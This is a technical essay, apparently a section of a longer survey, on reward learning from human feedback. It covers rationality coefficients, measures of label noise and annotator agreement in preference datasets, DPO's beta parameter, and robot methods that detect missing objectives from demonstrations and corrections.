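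The diagnostic therefore needs either a restrictive class of reward functions, such as weighted sums of a few features, or behaviour from several environments. For example, suppose the robot records the cup's position but not the woman's. If she always sits in the same chair, a flexible reward can give low values to positions near the chair and predict her choices perfectly. Once she moves to another chair, no single reward over cup positions can explain her choices in both places.

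Counting parameters shows why this works more generally. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 30 free probabilities, because the four in each state must add up to 1. A reward for each state and action has 40 free numbers, enough to match all 30. Two environments have 60 free probabilities but only 40 reward values, so most pairs of policies are impossible to match. Fitting β doesn't help, since it only rescales the same 40 numbers. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the same result takes more environments.

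The learner has to fit one reward to all the environments together. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned in one environment can lead to the wrong policies in another where actions have different effects, even when the behavioural model is exactly right. This happens because several rewards explain the behaviour in the first environment equally well. When a learned reward fails in a new environment, the cause may therefore be this ambiguity and not a missing objective. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining environments reduces the ambiguity.

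### Reward or planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper problem that more environments don't solve. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills, mistakes and biases. Its first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

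It would be natural to rule out such explanations as contrived, by preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward. They argue that this fails too, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Three absurd pairs are about as short as any that fit:

- a person who wants nothing, with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour;
- a person who wants to do exactly what they did, with a planner that picks the most rewarding action at each step;
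- a person who wants to avoid exactly what they did, with a planner that picks the least rewarding action at each step.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate. The paper presents this last step as a conjecture, but it does prove that reversing both the reward and the planner gives a pair of about the same length as the original. So the woman who wants the cup away from her could just as well be someone who wants it close and reliably acts against that wish.

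This assumes that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want or how rational they are, and it can't get these from behaviour alone.

The Boltzmann model with β ≥ 0 is an assumption of this kind. It fixes the planner except for one number, and by ruling out negative values of β it excludes people who reliably choose the worse option. Combined with a restrictive class of reward functions, it makes predictions that the data can contradict, so a learner can still detect misfit despite the theorem. But the theorem does mean that behaviour alone can't show which part of the model is at fault. Suppose another woman cares only about the table but habitually picks whichever route passes farther from her, even though the distance makes no difference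 to her. She could make exactly the same choices as the woman in the example. Adding a body feature to the reward would fit both women perfectly but describe the goals of only one. A rise in temperature can show that the reward class and the planner together fail to fit the behaviour, but attributing this failure to the reward class requires a further assumption.

### Scale in neural reward models

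A neural reward model has no short list of weights to normalise, and its standard loss has no β, so the raters' noise affects the size of the score gaps. If raters prefer one kind of answer 60% of the time, a well-fitted network scores it 0.41 higher than the alternative; if they prefer it 95% of the time, the gap is 2.94. Factors other than rater noise can also shrink these gaps.

Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that helps prevent overfitting, can raise the fitted temperature. In the robot's one-number model, adding a penalty of 0.05β² to the average loss lowers the best-fitting β from 0.45 to 0.32, so the temperature rises from 2.2 to 3.1 with no change in the woman's choices.

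Training length also matters. If the robot starts at β = 0 and adjusts it by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, β reaches about 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.28 after 40, and eventually converges to 0.45. Stopping early would make her look noisier than she is. A large network can have the opposite problem. Once it ranks every training pair correctly, larger score gaps always reduce the loss, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, so the scores keep growing until training stops or a penalty limits them. If each pair of answers appears only once, a large enough network can match every label, so misfit can show up only on held-out pairs.

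Fitting a temperature after training doesn't recover how noisy the raters were. A calibrated model trained on careless raters and one trained on careful raters would both get T = 1, because the scale of each model's scores already reflects its raters' noise.

To compare two reward models, a developer could rescale both so that their score gaps on the same set of pairs have a standard deviation of 1, and then fit β to held-out labels. This is like setting the weights to unit norm, but applied to outputs. It has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the answers in those pairs differ equally in value to both groups of raters. It is safer to compare quantities that don't depend on the scale, such as predicted probabilities or the average loss. For example, the robot's loss is 0.668 whether a step towards the table earns one point or two.

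### The other β in preference training

In direct preference optimization (DPO), β is something else. The method keeps the language model π close to a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. Its loss for a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

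β multiplies a difference inside the logistic function, as the rationality coefficient does, but it comes from DPO's assumption that the ideal model maximises reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The loss puts this reward into a Bradley-Terry model whose rationality coefficient is 1.

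A larger β therefore pulls the trained model more strongly towards the reference model. For a predicted preference of 73%, the bracket must equal 1/β. At β = 1, the trained model must raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of 2.7, relative to the reference model. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

Developers choose this β rather than estimating it from the raters. *The Missing Coefficients* fits a temperature to each simulated user's choices, but sets β to 0.1 when it trains models with DPO for comparison. The two parameters still interact, because the raters' coefficient multiplies β inside the loss. If that coefficient were 0.5 instead of the usually assumed 1, training with β = 0.2 would produce the same model as training with β = 0.1 when the coefficient is 1.

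## Measuring how noisy the human labels are

The robot's fitted temperature of 2.2 would be normal for a careless person and too high for a careful one. To tell which the woman is, the designer needs to know her noise floor, which is how inconsistent she is when she judges the same item again. No reward function can remove this inconsistency. The designer can estimate it without a reward model by showing her some pairs twice, having several people judge each pair, or including pairs so easy that she would get them wrong only by a slip.

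### Asking the same question twice

Suppose the robot shows the woman some of its pairs again a few days later. If she picks the first route with probability p each time, and the two answers are independent, they match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

The fitted model gives every pair the same p, 61.1%, but her real probability depends on whether the first route also keeps the cup farther from her body:

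| | Chance she picks the first route | First route both times | Second route both times | Same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First route farther from her | 95.3% | 90.7% | 0.2% | 91.0% |
| First route nearer to her | 26.9% | 7.2% | 53.4% | 60.7% |
| Average of the two | 61.1% | 49.0% | 26.8% | 75.8% |
| Fitted model | 61.1% | 37.3% | 15.1% | 52.5% |

When the robot asks her the same question twice, she gives the same answer 76% of the time, compared with the 52% the model predicts. She is more consistent than predicted because something the robot doesn't record is the same on both occasions and leads her to the same choice. The model counted this influence as noise. A woman who cared only about the table and had a true β of 0.45 would give the same answer just 52% of the time, so repeating questions can distinguish two people whose original records look identical.

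The size of the gap has a simple meaning. If p varies from pair to pair around an average p̄, then

$$\text{agreement} = \bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Half of the 23-point gap is 0.117, which is the variance of the hidden probabilities, so their standard deviation is 0.34. If the designer guesses that there are two equally common kinds of pair, the probabilities must be 0.61 ± 0.34, or 95% and 27%. These values are correct, and the designer found them without knowing that her body played any part.

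Repeats also show how much a better model could gain. The robot's average squared error is 0.238, measured between its predicted probability and her actual choice, coded as 1 or 0. The lowest possible average is 0.121, which is half the rate at which her two answers to a repeated question differ. So about half of the robot's error is noise it can't remove, and the rest comes from what it leaves out.

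This takes a moderate number of repeats. Out of 100 repeated pairs, the fitted model predicts about 52 matches, give or take 5, and she would produce about 76. With only 20 repeats, she would match herself about 15 times, but the careless woman would match herself at least that often about 3% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Position* that 5–8% of each annotator's items be repeated, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but a developer would have to pool repeats from many people to estimate a noise floor within a few points.

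### What repeated preference labels show

Few preference datasets contain repeat judgments by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test in which people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information. Ten of them came back after three days and judged a total of 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

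The Boltzmann model predicts a difference in that direction, because choices should be less noisy when the options are further apart. But with so few pairs, a 15-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The strength grade comes from the first answer, so the "much better" group includes pairs where the person made a mistake the first time.

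Even so, these rates can help check noise levels that developers set by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a training method that treats four grades of preference as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% certain. A person who favours one answer with 95% probability would repeat the choice 90% of the time. If all the pairs in a grade are equally hard, the measured repeat rates of 74% and 59% correspond to probabilities of only about 85% and 71%. The grades in the two papers don't match exactly, but the measured rates don't support a figure as high as 95%.

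A low repeat rate can mean inattention or close calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, separate the two with a model in which an annotator attends to an item with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. An attentive annotator still changes the answer with probability δ/2, so

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

The 68% in the memory study gives η(1 − δ) = 0.36. This value fits people who pay attention every time but often find the answers hard to tell apart. It also fits people who pay attention to about a third of the items and never waver on those.

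Liu, Wang and colleagues prefer repeats to having an expert check the labels, because the expert may want something different. They also calculated that expert checks would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of the four preference datasets they examined, because so many pairs were close. But their comparison treats δ as a small constant. Under the Boltzmann model, an attentive person has δ = 4p(1 − p), which reaches 1 for an evenly matched pair, so close pairs make repeats less informative too. The woman in the running example, who always pays attention, has an average δ of 0.48.

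### When repeats mislead

People may remember their earlier answers and repeat them to be consistent. If someone does this for a fraction m of the questions, the agreement rate rises from A to m + (1 − m)A. The careless woman, with A = 52%, would reach 76% by remembering about half of her answers, and the designer would wrongly conclude that a feature was missing. Waiting longer before asking again and reversing the order of the options both help, but over a gap of weeks people change their minds, and those changes count as noise.

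Some evidence suggests that people remember this kind of choice poorly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Some of the explanations still fitted the original choice, so people may have remembered more than they reported. The experiment tested whether people recognise their choices, not whether they would make the same choices again.

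A consistent bias is harder to deal with because the annotator repeats it every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". That person will pass any repeat test, as will someone who always picks the longer answer. The woman who cares only about the table but habitually picks routes farther from her would also give the same answer again 76% of the time, so we can't tell from repeats whether the robot's model is missing a goal or a habit.

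### Flips and temperature on easy pairs

Easy pairs, where the reward difference is large, can distinguish a temperature from a flip rate. As the difference grows, accuracy approaches 1 under the Boltzmann model, but only 1 − ε with a flip rate of ε.

In the running example, three different women could pick the route nearer the table 61% of the time. To tell them apart, the designer can make one route nearer by 2, 5 or 10 points instead of 1, while distance to her body still adds or subtracts 2 for the woman who cares about it:

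| What explains the 61% | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | Same answer twice, at 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the table, β = 0.45 | 61% | 71% | 90% | 99% | 52% |
| Cares only about the table, β = 1, flips 26% of labels | 61% | 68% | 74% | 74% | 52% |
| Also cares about distance to her body, β = 1 | 61% | 74% | 98% | over 99.9% | 76% |

The woman who flips labels picks the better option at most 74% of the time, however obvious the choice. If the model has no flip term, her fitted temperature depends on which questions the designer asked. It is 2.2 on the 1-point pairs and 9.6 on the 10-point pairs.

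The woman who also cares about distance to her body becomes almost perfectly predictable once the table difference is large enough to outweigh that concern. This only works because the concern is limited. If the routes with large table differences also differed greatly in distance to her body, she would keep making choices the robot couldn't explain.

Flipped labels also look like a higher temperature in a neural reward model, because they shrink the gaps between its scores. When people prefer one kind of answer 95% of the time, flipping 16% of the labels cuts the score gap from 2.94 to 1.42. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, after randomly flipping some of the labels. Flipping 16% of them halved the average gap in a model with 86 million parameters, and flipping 33% halved it in a model with 2 billion. Accuracy fell by only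 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were flipped.

Efficient data collection tends to leave out the easy pairs that would reveal flips. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their statistical survey of RLHF, the information a comparison gives about the reward weights is proportional to p(1 − p). All else being equal, a pair with a 99% favourite gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as an evenly matched one, so a method that selects informative pairs will avoid it. The designer has to add easy pairs on purpose, and shouldn't use the reward model under test to choose them, because a model with a missing feature may predict a clear favourite where the person finds the choice hard.

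*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines two checks on label noise in a study where people rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. Annotators judged some pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed, and gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which should get the top rating. They got it in 46 of 48 judgments, and the other two were one point lower.

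For preferences, pairs of identical answers can't be used to check the labels because neither answer is better. A designer could instead pair a good answer with one that is plainly off topic. Even if annotators got all 48 such pairs right, the flip rate ε could still be as high as about 6%, so the result would not rule out the 5% that Christiano and colleagues assumed. ε is worth measuring partly because some training losses can correct for flips once the developer knows how common they are.

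### Agreement between annotators

Many datasets have several labels per item from different people, and developers often treat the agreement rate as a measure of noise. If everyone wanted the same things and was equally careful, two people would agree as often as one person agrees with herself, but otherwise they agree less. Suppose a man with β = 1 cares only about the table and judges the same pairs as the woman. He matches himself 61% of the time and she matches herself 76%, but they agree with each other only 55% of the time. Some of their disagreement comes from a difference in values, so more careful labelling wouldn't remove it.

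Recent agreement figures vary with the task and the available answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Researchers often convert such figures to kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so 71.4% gives a κ of (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.43. Agreement was higher for law and regulation (κ = 0.50) than for the arts (κ = 0.35). In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people picked the better of two research proposals, and a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.24.

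Ties account for some of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, κ averaged 0.68. A form with no tie option would force people to pick a side even when they can't tell which answer is better, and those picks could look like carelessness.

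The rate of unanimous agreement also depends on the number of annotators and labels. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that all five annotators gave the same label to about 25% of items. This figure isn't directly comparable to 57.8%, because five people are less likely than three to be unanimous, and these five had more than two labels to choose from.

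The research-report study treats its 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.7%, and the study concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But a model can do better than the agreement rate. Two people can disagree because either of them slipped, whereas a good model always predicts the likelier answer and is wrong only when the one person it is predicting goes the other way. If the agreement rate is A, the best possible accuracy lies between

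$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The limit on accuracy is at the bottom of the range when every pair is either certain or a coin toss, and at the top when all pairs are equally hard. In the running example the range is 76% to 86%, and a robot whose model included both features would get 84%. For the research reports the range is 71% to 83%, so the model may be anywhere from 6 to 17 points below the limit. If the test labels are majority votes, the limit is even higher. The agreement rate therefore can't show that the remaining error is ambiguity, and some of it may be structure that the model misses.

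### Inconsistency across similar prompts

When a dataset has no exact repeats, researchers sometimes compare a person's ratings of similar items. Ghafouri and colleagues did this to argue that many preference labels don't reflect genuine preferences. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts is. Both use scales of roughly 0 to 100.

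The researchers used a language model to score how close two prompts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical, and kept pairs scoring at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for the two items differed by 15 points or more. In the main results, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In the appendix, they apply the same 15-point threshold to 43,933 PRISM pairs and find 55% inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

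One person scored the same chatbot greeting at 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. This was one of 44 exact repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues examined closely, all selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points. Because of this selection, the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often, so they can't provide a noise floor.

The PluriHarms comparisons are between different prompts, which a consistent person may have reasons to rate differently. For example, two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems counted as equivalent, but their average ratings were 80 and 65. If annotators were only being careless, the averages should have been about the same. People seem to have reacted to something in the wording, and a model that ignored the wording would treat that reaction as noise.

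A different measure lies behind the paper's best-known result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels that all three gave. For each annotator a and each theme t with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

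$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{average variance of random groups of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings overall. The researchers then split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew groups of five, and classed a prompt as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50.

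Drawing from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the majority for 17 of the 150 prompts. Drawing from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which seems to be where the headline figure comes from. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators would by itself account for 11.3%. The prompts also make flips more likely than usual, because *PluriHarms* deliberately includes many borderline cases.

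More importantly, the ratio includes variation that isn't random error. Someone who rates a mild prompt about animal cruelty at 20 and a graphic one at 95 may be making a careful distinction, but the gap increases the variance within the theme and so counts as inconsistency. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half changes whose standards the labels reflect. That would be an improvement only if the stricter ratings were more accurate, and the ratio doesn't measure accuracy.

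Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency was not a stable personal trait. Age, politics, education and other characteristics predicted almost none of it. In their statistical model, differences between annotators made up about 11% of the unexplained variance, differences between themes about 51%, and the remainder 37%. Part of the share for themes may come from the measure itself, because a theme that mixes mild and severe prompts gives everyone a high ratio. If the finding holds, though, a single β per annotator isn't enough, and a developer would need to estimate the noise floor separately for each kind of question. Liu, Shi and Sun also object to models that fit a single β per annotator, because a person can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

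### Noise rates based on a model's errors

When a dataset has only one label per item, researchers often look for labels that a trained model finds surprising. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report these estimates:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels flagged as possible noise |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
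| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.44% |

Cleanlab, a program that flags labels when a classifier's predictions contradict them, flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF. This count is separate from the paper's own method, which uses optimal transport to leave out suspicious labels while training a reward model. Because the study scores each response individually, Cleanlab could flag a label even when the person was right to choose a poor response over a worse one.

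We can check the 39% estimate against how often people agree on labels. If 39% of labels were flipped at random, two labels for the same item would agree only 52% of the time. The HH-RLHF paper reports 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. That implies a flip rate of about 24% if both groups made errors equally often, or 37% if the researchers made none. The 50 people in Wu's experiment agreed with existing HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 33% if they made errors as often as the original annotators. These calculations treat every disagreement as an error, so real differences in preference would make the flip rate lower. The labels may be very noisy, but 39% is probably too high for random flips alone.

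The running example shows how a missing objective can inflate such an estimate. Suppose a filter flags every label that disagrees with the prediction of the robot's table-only model. It flags the 39% of the woman's labels in which she chose the route farther from the table. This figure is close to the one for HH-RLHF only by coincidence. Of the flagged labels, 94% are correct by her own reward. The filter also misses 85% of her real mistakes, because in those cases she chose the route nearer the table, as the model predicted.

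Pan and colleagues' method assumes that correct labels are more consistent across similar items than noisy ones are, and they note that systematic noise could break this assumption. The running example has the reverse problem, because the correct labels look inconsistent to a model without the right feature. Their experiments don't cover that case. Pan and colleagues artificially reversed labels in the three datasets with the lowest estimated noise, so they knew which labels were wrong. The method did better than the alternatives on most measures, but this doesn't show that the labels it flagged in HH-RLHF are mistakes.

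Deleting the flagged labels would also hide the problem. In the running example, every remaining label favours the route nearer the table. The robot's model then fits the data perfectly, and the best-fitting temperature falls from 2.2 to zero.

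## Using the temperature to detect missing objectives in robot learning

Once the designer has fixed the reward scale and measured the person's noise floor, a fitted β well below that person's usual value could mean that the robot's model is missing something. Bobu and colleagues took this idea from research on predicting where pedestrians will walk, turned it into a working method for a robot arm in 2018, and extended it in 2020.

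### From pedestrian prediction to robot objectives

A drone flying through a room has to predict where a person walking there will go next. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) programmed a small quadcopter to assume that the person is taking the shortest route to a known goal, with Boltzmann noise set by β. If she steps around a coffee spill that the quadcopter can't see, the detour looks irrational under this model. Fisac and colleagues proposed treating β as the robot's confidence in its model, not as a measure of the person's rationality. At every step, the quadcopter updates a probability distribution over about ten values of β, gradually discounting old evidence so that β can change. When β is low, the predictions spread over more of the room and the quadcopter plans more cautiously.

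To test this, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a quadcopter flying through the same space. They compared the fitted β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. With a known goal and no obstacles, all three did about equally well. With the unseen spill, the quadcopter that fitted β arrived sooner and almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while the other two came closer. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but fitting β saved several seconds.

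When β is low, the quadcopter should predict the person's motion less confidently, whether the person is wandering aimlessly or avoiding a spill, so the cause hardly matters. The cause does matter when a robot is learning what someone wants.

### A joint belief over reward weights and β

An ordinary Bayesian robot keeps a probability for each set of reward weights θ. Bobu and colleagues instead keep a probability for each combination of θ and β. After a demonstration x, the update is

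$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta,\beta)\, b(\theta,\beta)$$

where b is the belief before the demonstration and P(x | θ, β) is its Boltzmann probability. The weights have unit norm, so values of β are comparable across hypotheses. For each θ, the robot finds the most probable β, and it raises a flag if

$$\arg\max_{\beta}\, b'(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

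where ε is a threshold. The condition covers every θ because a wrong hypothesis will usually have a low β even when the right one is available.

The running example shows what such a belief looks like. Suppose the robot has seen 100 pairs, and the woman picked the route nearer the table 61 times. The robot considers two hypotheses, that she wants the cup nearer the table or farther from it, and the nine values of β that Bobu and colleagues used, from 0.01 to 100. If all 18 combinations start out equally likely, the belief becomes:

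| β | Wants it nearer | Wants it farther |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.03 | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 54.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.2% | about 0 |
| 3 to 100 | about 0 | about 0 |

The most probable β is 0.3 under "nearer" and 0.01 under "farther", so the robot raises a flag if ε is 1. It is also much less certain about the table. The odds in favour of "nearer" are about 7.5 to 1, compared with 3.6 billion to 1 from the same choices when β was fixed at 1, because the two hypotheses make almost the same predictions at a low β. After 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the robot would again be practically certain of "nearer", but it would still raise the flag because the most probable β would still be 0.3.

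The careless woman with a true β of 0.45 would raise the same flag, so the designer still needs to compare the fitted β with the person's noise floor.

### What happened with real demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot always had the same three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. It considered 19 ways of weighting them. Since nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible path, 1,500 sampled paths stood in for the full set. The experimenters varied the instructions:

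| Instruction | Feature modelled? | Demonstrations taken singly | All 12 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 | Right weights, β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights | Low β for all weights, more clearly |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some, low β for all weights in others | Low β, slightly higher for "avoid the laptop" |
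| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Right weights, fairly high β |

In the first two results, β is high when the robot has the right feature and low when it doesn't, as the method requires. But pooling the laptop demonstrations lowered the most probable β from about 100, for a single good demonstration, to about 1, because two people had passed too close to the laptop and a single β was fitted to everyone. Mistakes have the same effect when people choose between pairs of routes. If someone picks the better route in 10 pairs out of 10, the best-fitting β is infinite, but with two mistakes in 12 it is ln(10/2), or 1.6. With a threshold of 10, the method would therefore accept a good laptop demonstration on its own but raise a false alarm about the group.

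The table task caused a different problem. The robot's feature adds up the distance to the table at every point on the path, so the ideal demonstration moves the cup straight down and then along just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot's model treated as noise. Because so many of them did this, it was probably a systematic difference between the feature and what people meant by "close to the table". With 12 demonstrations the robot did identify the right weights, but a flag after a single demonstration would have sent the designer looking for a missing feature when the problem was the definition of an existing one.

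### When a known feature stands in for the missing one

The different starting position exposed a more serious failure. From there, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it well away from the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot concluded with a high β that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Other people took a direct path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β under every hypothesis. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020), a short summary of the work, reports that poorly explained demonstrations always produced a low β for all hypotheses, but the demonstrations that happened to avoid the laptop are an exception.

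Bobu and colleagues consider the robot's inference reasonable because the robot can still do the original task using the other feature. That works only as long as avoiding the laptop also means avoiding the person. The problem is also hard for the robot to notice. When people were trying to avoid the laptop, most demonstrations strongly supported that goal, but two didn't. In the correlated task, some strongly supported it and others didn't. A robot that doesn't know the instructions has to decide from these proportions whether it has a few poor teachers or is missing a feature.

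So far in the running example, the two features have been unrelated. Suppose the woman now sits where they usually agree. Her preferences and her true β of 1 stay the same, and the robot still models only the table:

| Pairs in which the nearer route also keeps the cup farther from her | How often she picks the nearer route | Fitted β | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.1% | 0.45 | 2.2 |
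| 68% | 73.4% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 88.4% | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 95.3% | 3.00 | 0.33 |

At 90%, the fitted temperature is half its true value, even though an objective is missing. The fit attributes both concerns to the table, so she looks more careful than she is. At 68%, the two effects almost cancel out, and even a designer who knew her β exactly would see nothing wrong with the fit.

The robot's mistakes are mostly in the pairs where the features conflict. In the 90% case, it predicts that she will pick the nearer route in 88% of those pairs, but she does so in only 27%. Repeated questions still give some warning, but less than before. She would give the same answer twice 88% of the time, while the model predicts 80%. That gap is 8 points, compared with 23 when the features were unrelated.

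Changing the scene is more revealing. If she moves to a chair where the two features are unrelated again, the robot's average loss rises to 0.91, worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss, and refitting β lowers it to 0.45. Neither fitted value of β identifies the missing feature, but the two differ by a factor of more than four, and changing chairs shouldn't affect her carelessness that much.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, use a similar idea to separate correlated features. In one of their tasks, a cup stands next to a laptop, and the robot should avoid only the laptop. When the training data showed the arm moving away from both objects, none of the four models tested identified which object mattered. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, so the change could only be about the laptop. With this data,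 a model that describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature. Two others learned to avoid too large an area, and the fourth never connected the feature with the laptop. Ngui and colleagues generated all the training data themselves, so it isn't yet clear how well ordinary users would do this. The method also works only for objects the robot already tracks.

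### Estimating β from a single push

Robots can analyse demonstrations afterwards, but they have to interpret a push while they are moving, and updating the full joint belief takes too long. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β without estimating the reward weights. They assume that the person first decides what feature values the new path should have, such as a certain distance to the table, and then chooses a push to produce them. They compare the push only with others that would produce the same feature values. The reward is the same for all of these, so it cancels out, leaving only the effort:

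$$P(u \mid \text{features}, \beta) \propto \beta^{k/2} \exp\!\big(-\beta\lambda\,[\,\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\,]\big)$$

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimator in the 2020 paper:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

The terms are:

- u is the push the person gave, measured as torques on the joints, and ‖u‖² is its effort.
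- u* is the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. The robot finds it by numerical optimisation.
- ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² is the wasted effort. The more effort the person wastes, the lower the estimate.
- λ is how much the person minds effort compared with the other costs. The 2018 version leaves it out.
- k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for this arm. Random errors in k directions waste k/(2βλ) of effort on average, so the formula picks the β for which the observed waste is typical.

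Suppose λ is 1 and only the downward part of a push changes the distance to the table. If someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 1 unit sideways, the effort is 3² + 1² = 10. Pushing straight down with 3 units would have changed the distance by the same amount with an effort of 9, so the wasted effort is 1 and β̂ is 3.5. If someone else pushes with 1 unit downwards and 3 units sideways, the effort is still 10, but a straight push would have taken an effort of only 1. The wasted effort is 9 and β̂ is 0.39, so the second person was probably trying to change something the robot doesn't model.

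The estimate also depends on how hard the person pushes. A push in the same mostly sideways direction but a third as strong wastes only a ninth as much effort, which raises β̂ back to 3.5. A light touch meant for a missing feature can therefore look like a clear instruction about the table. A single push provides only seven numbers, so β̂ could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three even if people's errors followed the model exactly.

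The robot then converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push. Instead of accepting or rejecting the push outright, it scales the change to its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

Here α is the learning rate and Φ gives the feature values of the path before and after the push. If p is 0.2, the weights move a fifth as far as in a standard learner, which in effect sets p to 1 for every push.

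### Evidence from corrections

To test whether β̂ separates explained from unexplained pushes, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 more people and asked them to push the arm once during each movement to correct its distance to the table, its distance to the person or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn during these trials. The researchers then calculated β̂ for the same pushes using sets of features that included or left out the relevant one.

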